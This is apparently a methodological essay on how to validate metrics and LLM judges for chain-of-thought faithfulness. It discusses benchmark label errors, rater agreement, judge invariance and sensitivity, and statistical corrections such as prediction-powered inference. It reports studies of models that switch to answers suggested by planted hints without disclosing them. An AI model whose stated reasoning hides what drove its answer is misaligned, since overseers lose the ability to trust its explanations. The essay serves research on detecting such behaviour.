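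Angdembay and colleagues found the mismatch by comparing the codes with the answers stored in the same release. Of the 789 traces with code 3 or 4, 785 had a stored answer that matched the correct one. They could reproduce the benchmark paper's accuracy figures only by reading the codes this way. Someone independently reported the problem on the project's public issue tracker on 9 July 2026, and the maintainers corrected the documentation on 27 July.

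The counts have changed as well:

| | Benchmark paper | Release of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, faithful | 605 | 682 |
| Correct answer, unfaithful | 185 | 107 |
| Wrong answer, faithful | 189 | 281 |
| Wrong answer, unfaithful | 204 | 233 |
| Total | 1,183 | 1,303 |

The set grew by 120 traces, but the group with correct answers and unfaithful reasoning shrank by 78. As a result, the share of unfaithful traces that end in a wrong answer rose from 52% to 69%. The older labels are no longer public, so outsiders can't tell how much of this shift comes from changed labels and how much from added or removed traces. The newer release also has a separate yes-or-no label for unfaithfulness, which conflicts with the four-way code on 56 traces.

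The labels can still be useful, but a claim such as "most unfaithful reasoning accompanies wrong answers" is strongly supported in one version of the data and barely true in the other, and the high kappas did not indicate this difference.

### Ratings without discussion

Many studies use a simpler method than FaithCoT-Bench's and ask people to rate faithfulness on a five-point scale. *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) tested how well raters agree when they do this. Ten people in a Korean-language group each rated 30 items, and three people in an English-language group each rated 200. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was at most 0.018 in either group.

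In the English group, pairs of raters gave the same grade 22.2% of the time, and chance would produce 21.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.222 − 0.217) / (1 − 0.217), or about 0.006. All three raters agreed on 4.5% of the items, compared with the 4% expected if each had picked among five grades at random.

Two people took part in both groups. One person's average rating was 0.8 points lower in the second group than in the first, and the other's was 1.4 points higher. Shin takes this as evidence that individual raters are unstable across languages and subjects. However, the Korean group rated claims from a Wikipedia-based dataset and the English group rated claims about biomedical research, so the two raters may simply have responded to different material. The near-zero agreement within each group is better evidence, because everyone in a group rated the same items.

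Shin also uses "faithfulness" in another sense, to mean that the supplied evidence supports the reasoning. Raters can check this by reading. If untrained raters can't agree about something they can read, there is little reason to expect them to do better with a process they can't see.

### Three classifiers on the same traces

Labelling by hand is slow, so large studies usually rely on automatic classifiers. Young applied three of them to the same 10,276 traces from 12 open-weight models. In every trace, the model had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a planted hint, so there was always an influence to report.

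One classifier searches for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". Another, the pipeline, uses the same patterns and then asks a panel of three language models to vote on the traces that match none of them. The last is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which judges whether the trace presents the hint as a reason for the answer. These are the percentages of traces that each one called faithful, overall and for four of the models:

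| | Patterns | Pipeline | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |

The pipeline ranks Qwen3.5-27B as the most faithful of the 12 models, while Sonnet ranks it seventh. OLMo-3.1-32B is ninth in the pipeline's ranking and third in Sonnet's. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. Published figures for DeepSeek-R1 range from 39% to 95%. Earlier studies, which used other prompts and hints, reported 39% and, in Chua and Evans's case, 59%.

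The overall rates understate the disagreement, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The pipeline and Sonnet differ by 12.9 percentage points overall but give different labels to 27% of the traces. They disagree most about hints in which a person suggests an answer:

| | Sonnet: faithful | Sonnet: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: faithful | 1,095 | 883 |
| Pipeline: unfaithful | 2 | 54 |

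The pipeline and Sonnet agree on 1,149 of these 2,034 traces, or 56.5%. The pipeline labels 97% of the traces "faithful" and Sonnet labels 54% that way, so they would agree about 53.7% of the time by chance, and kappa is only 0.06. Even for the type of hint on which they agreed most, kappa was 0.42.

Young gives a typical example, in which the model notes that the professor suggested B, goes through its own analysis and adds that it also arrives at B. The patterns match the mention of the professor, so the trace is counted as faithful. Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because the trace presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible. Sonnet's seems closer to the usual definition of faithfulness, since the model had chosen a different answer before the hint appeared. But Sonnet was more lenient than the pipeline when the answer was hidden in a question's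 metadata. It accepted a remark about the "expected format" as an acknowledgement of the hint, and so counted more traces as faithful.

Young had no human labels, so the comparison shows that, for any single construct, at least some of the classifiers measure it poorly, but not which ones. The reported overall rate of 74.4% for the patterns alone doesn't match Young's breakdown by type of hint, which implies about 82%. The pipeline and Sonnet figures are consistent with their breakdowns.

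### Judges and inserted errors

A researcher who puts a fault into a text knows the right label in advance. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) started from 450 solutions to math problems in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the previous steps, for instance by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

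Mittal and Arike then gave three LLM judges two tasks. In one, the judge saw the solution up to a certain step and had to say whether that step followed. In the other, it saw the whole solution and had to find the bad step. To measure false alarms, they also ran both tasks on the original solutions.

| Judge | Bad steps flagged | Good steps flagged | Exact bad step found | Sound solutions flagged |
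|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 catches the most bad steps partly because it flags so many steps, both good and bad. If one step in ten were bad, DeepSeek would flag 95 bad steps and 266 good ones out of 1,000, so only 26% of the steps it flagged would be bad. For o4-mini, the figure would be about 50%.

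On whole solutions, the judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered versions, but also in 40% to 55% of the sound ones. When they reported an error, they tended to place it too early. Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges stop at the first step that looks suspicious.

Another task tested whether judges notice missing reasoning. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps in solutions and asked the judges to score completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps gone, the judges' average scores ranged from 2.9 to 3.3, while the reference average was 2.17. With only 10% gone, DeepSeek gave about 95% of the solutions full marks, and its scores did not correlate with the reference scores.

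The completeness references are weaker evidence than the inserted errors because they come from GPT-4.1, one of the three judges. GPT-4.1 had the advantage of seeing the original solution and the deleted steps when it wrote them. The references don't obviously favour GPT-4.1's own judgments, since o4-mini's average was closer to them at every level of deletion. But they may still be too harsh, because a solution that omits some routine algebra can be complete enough for most readers.

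C2-Faith also measures only whether a judge can follow an argument, which is narrower than its name suggests, because no model used the inserted steps to reach an answer. A good judge on C2-Faith should flag a mistaken step even when the step is faithful, meaning that it accurately records the model's reasoning.

### Ignoring what is irrelevant and noticing what matters

The false alarms show why a judge has to pass two tests. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define them in terms of edits. If an edit leaves the construct alone, for example by changing only the formatting, the judge's verdict should stay the same. If an edit changes the construct, the verdict should change. For a judge $J$, a text $x$ and an edited text $Tx$, the two scores are

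$$S=\Pr[J(x)=J(Tx)]\ \text{for irrelevant edits},\qquad R=\Pr[J(x)\neq J(Tx)]\ \text{for relevant edits}.$$

$S$ is the judge's invariance and $R$ is its sensitivity. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has $S=1$ and $R=0$, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has $S=0$ and $R=1$. Both judges are worthless, but the average of $S$ and $R$ is 0.5 for each, the same as for a judge that does moderately well on both tests.

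Chen and colleagues argue that no single number can replace $S$ and $R$, though their proof shows slightly less than that. A harmonic mean, for instance, correctly gives both worthless judges a zero. But it also gives 0.6 to two judges with different faults, which someone choosing a judge needs to tell apart. One, with $S=0.9$ and $R=0.45$, misses more than half of the changes that matter. The other, with $S=0.45$ and $R=0.9$, changes its verdict after more than half of the changes that don't matter.

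If a judge gives grades and the researcher sets the passing grade, moving that cut-off can raise either $S$ or $R$ while lowering the other. Chen and colleagues therefore compare judges at similar levels of invariance.

One study tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. For the claim "the method may improve performance in this basin", a relevant edit might widen it to all basins or remove the word "may". Average invariance to cosmetic edits was 0.945, but average sensitivity to relevant edits was only 0.319. All seven judges were less sensitive to edits that made a claim more confident than to edits that made it broader.

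Three annotators independently judged which edits changed what a claim said. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.776, far above anything in Shin's study. Human labels can be a good standard when the property being labelled is in the text itself and the question is precise. The annotators also found that some padding meant to be irrelevant, such as "as is well known", made claims stronger. Chen and colleagues dropped both types of edit that lengthened the text because the annotators didn't agree on them well enough.

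The same pair of tests could be used on a faithfulness judge. If the prompt contained a planted hint, a relevant edit might delete the sentence in the trace disclosing that the model followed the hint, and an irrelevant edit might reword that sentence.

Agreement with existing labels can't replace these tests, because a judge could match more than half of the labels without considering quality. Chen and colleagues built predictors that used only surface features of the text and compared them with five public sets of labels. The predictors reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons.

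Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, propose checking a judge's consistency before comparing its ratings with people's. They add typos, line breaks or synonyms to the judge's prompt and fit a statistical model from educational testing, which separates the quality of each item from the way the judge uses its rating scale. To pass, the judge must use the scale in nearly the same way under every prompt, and at least 70% of the variation in the quality estimates must reflect differences between items. This is a sensible first step, but "quality" means whatever the judge responds to consistently. A judge that always preferred longer answers could pass, and if the human raters shared that preference, it would also do well in the later comparison.

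### Responders with a known order

Another way to test a judge is to have it score responders whose correct order is fixed by design. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, did this for emotional-support conversations, where they estimate that agreement between human raters levels off at a correlation of about 0.45. They built synthetic responders with specified traits and used theory to predict which would score higher on their rubric. The scores matched 13 of the 16 predictions.

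If each prediction had been a coin toss, 13 or more would come true about 1% of the time. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the true success rate is wide, roughly 57% to 93%. The test also assumes that the responders have their intended traits. A responder built to show a trait clearly is probably easier to place than an ordinary model, so success here may not carry over to the small differences between two real systems.

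### Judging research proposals

For some kinds of judgement, researchers can't establish the correct ranking in advance. The value of a research proposal, for example, depends partly on how the research turns out, which no one can determine from the text. A researcher who wants to test a judge on proposals has to rely on experts' opinions.

Suppose a judge picks the better proposal in each of 100 pairs and agrees with the experts on 60. Guessing would usually get between 40 and 60 right, so this is only weak evidence of skill. If a second group of experts agreed with the first on only 75 pairs, some of the judge's apparent mistakes might be errors in the labels.

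### What a correlation of 0.92 can establish

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) is a typical example of using a judge as a standard. Its method, DST, tries to explain why a model misreads a prompt, such as when it interprets "bank" in the financial sense although the prompt mentions a river. At each layer, DST finds the words closest to the model's internal state. It then replaces words in the prompt and records how the probabilities change, which produces a map of the concepts that led to the answer.

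To compare DST with other methods, Bhatia and colleagues turned each method's output into a short explanation and asked an LLM judge to score its faithfulness. DST averaged 0.71 across four small models. Causal tracing, the best of the alternatives, averaged 0.59, and attention weights averaged 0.23. They also report a correlation of 0.92 with the judge over 100 explanations.

The comparison has several strengths. Every explanation had the same length limit, the judge saw them in random order, and Bhatia and colleagues added a second dataset and a small human evaluation. Some of their evidence doesn't depend on the judge. The links in the map come from changes to the prompt, and a separate score based on the model's internal states predicts when the model will make a mistake.

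Sampling error in the correlation is only a minor concern. If the 100 explanations are independent, the 95% interval is about 0.88 to 0.95. The correlation is good evidence that the judge's scores aren't arbitrary, and that using them to rank a varied set of explanations would give much the same order as the source they were compared with.

It is much weaker evidence that the scores can separate good explanations from bad ones *within* a method. Suppose half of the explanations come from attention weights and score around 0.2 in both sets of scores, and the other half come from DST and score around 0.7. Suppose also that within each half, the two sets vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.07. The overall correlation is still about 0.93, even though the DST explanations' scores in one set don't predict their scores in the other. The correlation would also stay the same if the judge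 rated everything 0.2 too high.

The figure also can't show that the judge can detect faithfulness. The rubric requires the judge to assess whether an explanation correctly describes how a cue in the prompt affected the model's internal state, but the judge receives only the prompt, the model's answer, the correct label and the explanation. An invented explanation that named the right cue and a believable layer could score as well as a true one. Bhatia and colleagues could test this by altering the layers or links in some DST explanations while keeping the prose equally convincing. If the judge's scores didn't fall, they would be measuring plausibility.

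## What do wrong labels do to a metric's measured validity?

Label errors distort any statistic that compares a metric with the labels. The size and direction of the distortion depend less on the number of errors than on whether they are correlated with the metric's scores. Suppose a judge misses a fifth of the unfaithful traces. A good metric will look weaker than it is if the judge misses them at random, and can appear to do worse than chance if they are mostly traces that the metric flags.

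In this section, a positive case is an unfaithful trace, and "the truth" means whether a trace really is unfaithful, which nobody knows in practice.

### Errors unrelated to the metric

Suppose the judge's label is independent of the metric's score, given whether the trace is actually faithful. The judge then misses unfaithful traces at the same rate whether their scores are high or low, and the rate at which it wrongly flags faithful traces doesn't depend on the score either.

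Let $M$ be the metric's score, $T$ the truth (1 for unfaithful, 0 for faithful) and $J$ the judge's label. Going from faithful to unfaithful traces raises the average of $M$ by some amount $a$ and the average of $J$ by some amount $b$. Within each group $M$ and $J$ are unrelated, so their covariance comes entirely from the difference between the groups and equals $ab\,\mathrm{Var}(T)$. The covariance of $M$ with $T$ is $a\,\mathrm{Var}(T)$, and that of $J$ with $T$ is $b\,\mathrm{Var}(T)$. Substituting these and dividing by the standard deviations gives

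$$\mathrm{corr}(M,J)=\mathrm{corr}(M,T)\times\mathrm{corr}(T,J).$$

If a metric correlates 0.5 with the truth, a judge correlates 0.6 with the truth, and their mistakes are unrelated, the metric will correlate only 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6) with the judge. Statisticians call this shrinkage *attenuation*. Under the same assumption, the metric can't correlate better with the judge than the judge does with the truth. If a metric correlated 0.8 with this judge, the two must share some mistakes.

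For the AUROC, the relevant properties of the judge are its predictive values. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of traces labelled unfaithful that really are unfaithful. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of traces labelled faithful that really are faithful. Take a metric with a true AUROC of 0.70 and a judge with a PPV of 0.8 and an NPV of 0.9. The observed AUROC compares one trace labelled unfaithful with one labelled faithful, and there are four possibilities for what those two traces really are:

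| Labelled unfaithful, really | Labelled faithful, really | Chance of this pair | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| unfaithful | faithful | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.70 |
| unfaithful | unfaithful | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.50 |
| faithful | faithful | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.50 |
| faithful | unfaithful | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.30 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up gives 0.504 + 0.040 + 0.090 + 0.006 = 0.64. The same sum in symbols simplifies to

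$$\text{observed AUROC}-0.5=(\text{PPV}+\text{NPV}-1)\times(\text{true AUROC}-0.5).$$

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this relation, and *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) derives a more general version.

The measured difference keeps its direction as long as PPV + NPV exceeds 1, which only requires that a trace labelled unfaithful is more likely to be unfaithful than a trace labelled faithful is. The order of several metrics also stays the same, since the same factor shrinks all of their differences. But with a factor of 0.7, as here, it takes roughly twice as many traces to detect the same difference.

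Angdembay and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.349 for step removal. If the experts did better than chance and their mistakes were unrelated to the step-removal score, correct labels would put the AUROC even further below 0.5, at about 0.28 with a factor of 0.7. Wrong labels could therefore explain the inversion only if the experts' mistakes depended on something that also affects the score.

The factor also depends on how common unfaithful traces are. Suppose a judge correctly labels 85% of unfaithful traces and 85% of faithful ones. If half of all traces are unfaithful, PPV and NPV are both 0.85, the factor is 0.7, and a true AUROC of 0.70 is measured as 0.64. If only a tenth are unfaithful, the PPV falls to 0.39, because most of the traces the judge labels unfaithful are actually faithful. The NPV rises to 0.98, and the same metric's AUROC is measured as 0.57. A metric can therefore look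 worse on one dataset than on another, even with the same judge.

### Errors that depend on the metric

*Differential label error* means that the label mistakes depend on something the metric also responds to. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 traces are unfaithful. A metric flags 120 of those 200 (60%) and 320 of the 800 faithful ones (40%). The metric is weak but better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60.

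Suppose the metric mostly flags traces that the model wrote after settling on its answer, that such traces tend to read smoothly, and that smooth prose fools the judge. The judge then marks as unfaithful:

| Traces | Number | Share marked unfaithful | Marked unfaithful | Marked faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful, flagged | 120 | 40% | 48 | 72 |
| Unfaithful, not flagged | 80 | 90% | 72 | 8 |
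| Faithful, flagged | 320 | 5% | 16 | 304 |
| Faithful, not flagged | 480 | 20% | 96 | 384 |

The judge labels 48 + 72 + 304 + 384 = 808 traces correctly, or 80.8%. Its kappa with the truth is about 0.43, which many papers would report as moderate agreement. But the metric flagged 64 of the 232 traces the judge labels unfaithful (28%) and 376 of the 768 it labels faithful (49%). This difference is in the wrong direction, and one this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred million times.

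The judge in this example still does better than chance, with a PPV of 0.52 and an NPV of 0.90. If its mistakes had been unrelated to the metric, the attenuation formula would have given an observed AUROC of 0.54. The observed AUROC is instead 0.39. A researcher who assumed attenuation and tried to undo it would get 0.24, which is further from the true 0.60 than the uncorrected 0.39.

A much more accurate judge could have the same effect. If a judge was 94% accurate, making only 58 mistakes in the 1,000 traces, but every mistake was to call a flagged unfaithful trace faithful, the metric would again point slightly the wrong way. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes the general point that a model with 95% accuracy can still badly bias an analysis if its errors are related to the variables under study.

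Differential error can also raise a metric's measured validity, for instance when the metric and the judge both respond to wrong answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured a similar shared influence in ordinary chatbot evaluation. A judge's scores correlated 0.47 with reference scores across 5,000 prompts, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from some prompts getting better responses than others. For reasoning traces, comparing a metric with a judge within each question would remove the agreement that comes from differences in question difficulty.

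Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared the two kinds of error in a simulation of 10,000 patient records, in which a new drug made a side effect more likely. The true effect was 1.0 on the log-odds scale of a logistic regression. Three simulated annotators read the records for signs of the side effect:

| Annotator's mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
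| Mostly missed cases among patients on the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Mostly missed cases among the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator's labels gave the estimate closest to the true effect. In a validation study, the metric's score corresponds to the drug and the faithfulness label to the side effect.

### How often LLM labels lead to wrong conclusions

There is no large study of how often this happens to faithfulness metrics, but there are several in the social sciences, where researchers use language models to label texts and then test hypotheses with the labels. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) gives a simulated case in which 90% of the labels were correct, yet the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

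Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured the problem on real data. They took 37 labelling tasks from published studies and had 18 language models label the texts, using several prompts per model. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong when it differed from the one reached with human labels.

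The rate of wrong conclusions ranged from about 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest, compared with 53% for completely random labels. These rates average over two kinds of hypothesis, those with a significant effect in the human labels and those without. With GPT-4o's labels, 26% of the hypotheses without a significant effect appeared to have one. Of those with a significant effect, 32% appeared to have none and another 4% had the effect reversed. For the smallest models, reversals reached 16%.

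On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. High agreement between the human annotators did not predict a low error rate either. For several models and tasks, the models' labels also led to worse conclusions than labels to which Baumann and colleagues had added random mistakes until the F1 score was the same. This suggests that many of the models' mistakes were related to the groups being compared.

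The 31% figure is probably higher than the rate of serious errors caused by the labels. Baumann and colleagues count a switch from just under the significance threshold to just over it as a wrong conclusion, even if the estimate hardly changed. Error rates were highest near the threshold. The reversals are more serious, because both analyses had to be significant and have estimates in opposite directions.

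"LLM hacking" refers to wrong conclusions that come from the choice of model, prompt or settings. It doesn't require cheating, and the figures above describe researchers who choose at random among reasonable options. Someone who wanted a particular result could reach a wrong conclusion far more often. For 94% of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect, and for 68% of the real effects, at least one combination produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. The equivalent for a faithfulness metric would be to try several judges and report the one that agrees best with the metric.

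Most of the models in that study are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, used models up to GPT-5.5 to label American legislators' tweets as civil or uncivil. Human labels gave Republicans a slightly lower rate of incivility. All ten sets of LLM labels gave them a higher rate, and the difference was significant in eight. The agreement among the LLM labels was no sign that they were right, since the models tended to make mistakes on the same tweets. On two other datasets, the best models came close to the human result without any correction.

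Yang and Wang found something similar when they repeated a study of whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news. Two of eight models reversed the published result. In a second study, on children's essays, all eight models found that a teaching programme helped, but the estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 with human graders. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' scores did not produce the estimate closest to theirs.

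### Better labels for a random subset

The simplest remedy is to get better labels for a random sample of the traces and compare the metric with those labels alone. The better labels might come from a longer expert review or from a test that intervenes on the model. In the invented example, a random quarter of the 1,000 traces would contain, on average, 50 unfaithful and 200 faithful ones. The metric would flag 30 of the unfaithful traces (60%) and 80 of the faithful ones (40%). The 95% interval for that difference of 20 percentage points runs from about 5 to 35. The interval is wide but lies entirely above zero, whereas the judge's 1,000 labels gave a difference with the wrong sign.

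The same subset can reveal the differential error. On average, it would contain 30 flagged unfaithful traces, of which the judge had caught 12, and 20 unflagged ones, of which it had caught 18. Overall accuracy would not show this difference, so researchers should report the judge's error rates separately for high and low values of the metric.

The traces sent to experts have to be drawn at random. Researchers often send the ones on which two judges disagree, or the ones that look interesting, but a judge's error rate on those traces is a poor estimate of its error rate on the rest.

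Discarding 750 judge labels seems wasteful, and statisticians have developed several ways to use both sets.

### Correcting a proportion

The oldest method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists devised in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let $q_1$ be the judge's sensitivity, here the share of unfaithful traces it marks unfaithful, and $q_0$ its specificity, the share of faithful traces it marks faithful. If the true share of unfaithful traces is $\theta$, the share that the judge marks unfaithful will be $p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

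$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.232, $q_1$ is 120/200 = 0.60 and $q_0$ is 688/800 = 0.86. The corrected share is 0.092 / 0.46 = 0.20, which is exactly right. But a validation study needs the share of unfaithful traces among the flagged and among the unflagged, so that it can compare them. That requires separate error rates for the two groups:

| | Judge's raw share | Corrected with overall error rates | Corrected with the group's own rates | Truth |
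|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14.5% | 1.2% | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| Not flagged | 30.0% | 34.8% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

Using the overall rates makes the wrong conclusion look stronger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about the same mistake in comparisons between models, where researchers measure a judge's error rates once and apply them to every model. If the judge's error rates differ between models, correcting with shared rates can add a large bias.

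The correction also becomes less reliable as the judge gets closer to guessing, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies any error in estimating $p$, $q_0$ or $q_1$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in $p$. It also shows that the correction can still work when the labelled sample differs in some ways from the data it is applied to. For example, the labelled sample may contain a higher proportion of unfaithful traces than the full set, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

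### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a more general approach that needs no assumption about the judge's accuracy. For a mean, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(X_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-f(X_i)\big),$$

where $f(X)$ is the judge's label for a trace and $Y$ is the better label. The first term is the judge's average over all $N$ traces. The second is the average gap between the better label and the judge's, measured on the $n$ traces that have both.

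In the example, this correction raises the estimated unfaithful share of the 440 flagged traces from 14.5% to 27.3%. A random quarter of them is 110 traces, of which on average 30 are unfaithful and the judge marks 16, so the correction adds 14/110, or 12.7 percentage points. For the 560 unflagged traces, a random quarter has on average 20 unfaithful traces and the judge marks 42, so the estimate falls from 30.0% to 14.3%. Both corrected figures match the true shares. Estimates from real samples would vary around these values, but they would not be biased in either direction.

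The method assumes that the traces with better labels are a random sample of the traces under study, and that the judge's labels don't depend on the better ones. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that if the same data are used to train the predictor and to correct it, the predictor's errors look too small and the interval becomes too narrow. A team would have this problem if it had rewritten its judge's prompt until the judge agreed with the experts on those 250 traces.

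A poor judge can make the result less precise without biasing it. In the example, the interval for the flagged traces would be about 3% narrower than one based on the 110 better labels alone, while the interval for the unflagged traces would be about 11% wider. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the judge's labels by a weight $\lambda$, determined from the data, in both terms of the formula. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and 0 ignores the judge.

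### Design-based supervised learning

Often a metric gives a continuous score, and researchers want to know how the chance of unfaithfulness changes with it, perhaps after allowing for the length of the trace. Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), replaces each label with a corrected one that can go into an ordinary regression:

$$\tilde Y_i=\hat g_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i-\hat g_i).$$

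Here $\hat g_i$ is a prediction of the better label, based on the judge's label and anything else known about the trace. $R_i$ is 1 if the trace has a better label and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the researcher chose to obtain one. Suppose the prediction for a trace is 0, the better label is 1, and the researcher sampled a quarter of all traces. The corrected label is 0 + (1 − 0)/0.25 = 4. It falls outside the 0-to-1 scale because this trace also stands in for three others whose labels nobody checked.

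Traces may have different probabilities of being checked, as long as the researcher knows the probabilities and none is zero. For example, a researcher concerned mainly with flagged traces could check half of them and a tenth of the others. The method fails if someone picks traces by hand, because then no one knows the probabilities. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates existing software for both approaches, the packages ppi_py and dsl.

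DSL fixed the reversed result about legislators' tweets. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that, with DSL, the estimate from every set of LLM labels was within about 0.02 of the estimate from human labels, even for a set in which 48% of the labels were wrong. But when they gave DSL human labels for only 10% of the tweets, the intervals were 0.30 wide with the best LLM and 0.46 wide with the worst. The same human labels without an LLM gave an interval 0.25 wide. Combining three LLMs made the interval about as narrow as with the human labels alone.

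Baumann and colleagues similarly found that the corrections reduced false positives to roughly the intended rate but made the analysis miss many more real effects. With 1,000 human labels, analysing those labels alone gave the best balance between the two types of error.

Despite these results, judge labels can still be worth having. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many better labels a study needs, and the number falls as the judge predicts those labels more accurately. A study with a good judge may therefore need only a small checked subset. For faithfulness, where judges are often weak, researchers should first analyze the better labels alone.

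### When the better labels are also proxies

All of these methods move the result towards the better labels, which they treat as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people can tell whether a response is correct and that any disagreement between them has been settled. Baumann and colleagues dropped the texts on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining labels as free of error. Treating the better labels as the truth is reasonable for questions such as whether a tweet mentions content moderation, but much less reasonable for faithfulness when those labels come from experts who read the same text as the judge.

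If smooth prose misled the experts in the invented example exactly as it misled the judge, their labels on the 250 checked traces would match the judge's, and every correction term would be zero. The corrected estimates would still be that the metric flags 28% of unfaithful traces and 49% of faithful ones. The confidence interval would be valid for the metric's agreement with the experts, but it would have the wrong sign for faithfulness, because the metric actually flags unfaithful traces more often than faithful ones.

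## Can faithful and unfaithful explanations be made to order?

If smooth prose misleads the experts as well as the judge, more labelling by readers won't help. Researchers can instead construct explanations to be faithful or unfaithful. *SIFT* (2026) lists this approach, along with expert review, as a way to approximate the true label. The resulting labels don't depend on how a trace reads, but they are correct only if the construction worked, and constructed cases may differ from naturally occurring ones.

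### Comparing explanations in pairs

Suppose a researcher has many pairs of explanations and knows which one in each pair is more faithful. A metric's *diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which it gives the more faithful explanation the better score. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define it as

$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v),$$

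where $u\succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u\succ_F v$ means that metric $F$ ranks them that way.

Diagnosticity resembles the AUROC, except that it compares each faithful explanation only with its own unfaithful partner. Suppose a metric gives the faithful and unfaithful explanations 0.9 and 0.8 on one question, and 0.3 and 0.2 on another. Its diagnosticity is 1, but its AUROC is only 3/4, because the first question's unfaithful explanation (0.8) outscores the second's faithful one (0.3). A metric with high diagnosticity can compare two explanations of the same answer, but it may still be useless for deciding whether a single trace is faithful, since no single cut-off would work for every question.

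Chan and colleagues studied text classifiers, where an explanation gives each word a number for its importance. They used random numbers as the unfaithful explanations and took the more faithful ones from established methods, such as deleting each word and recording how much the output probability changed. They acknowledge that a method's ratings aren't guaranteed to be more faithful than random ones. But they prove that if the random explanation in each pair has less than a 5% chance of being the more faithful one, the measured diagnosticity is within 5 percentage points of the true value. They assumed that this chance was small and didn't measure it.

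Beating random numbers is a weak test, and it may have favored some metrics. The metric with the highest average, at 77% for one classifier and 76% for the other, removes the words that an explanation rates as important and measures how much the probability falls. The word-deletion method chooses its important words in nearly the same way.

### Ties

The lowest-scoring metric removes only the top-rated word and gives a 1 if the classifier's decision changes and a 0 if it doesn't. Its diagnosticity was between 3% and 17%, below the 50% that guessing on a continuous scale would give, because Chan and colleagues counted ties as failures. Removing a single word rarely changes the decision, whichever explanation picked the word, so both explanations usually score 0. The low diagnosticity therefore doesn't mean that the metric usually rates unfaithful explanations above faithful ones.

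Two invented metrics show the problem. Each ranks 100 pairs:

| | Right order | Tie | Wrong order | Diagnosticity, ties count 0 | Diagnosticity, ties count ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no metric | 7 | 90 | 3 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
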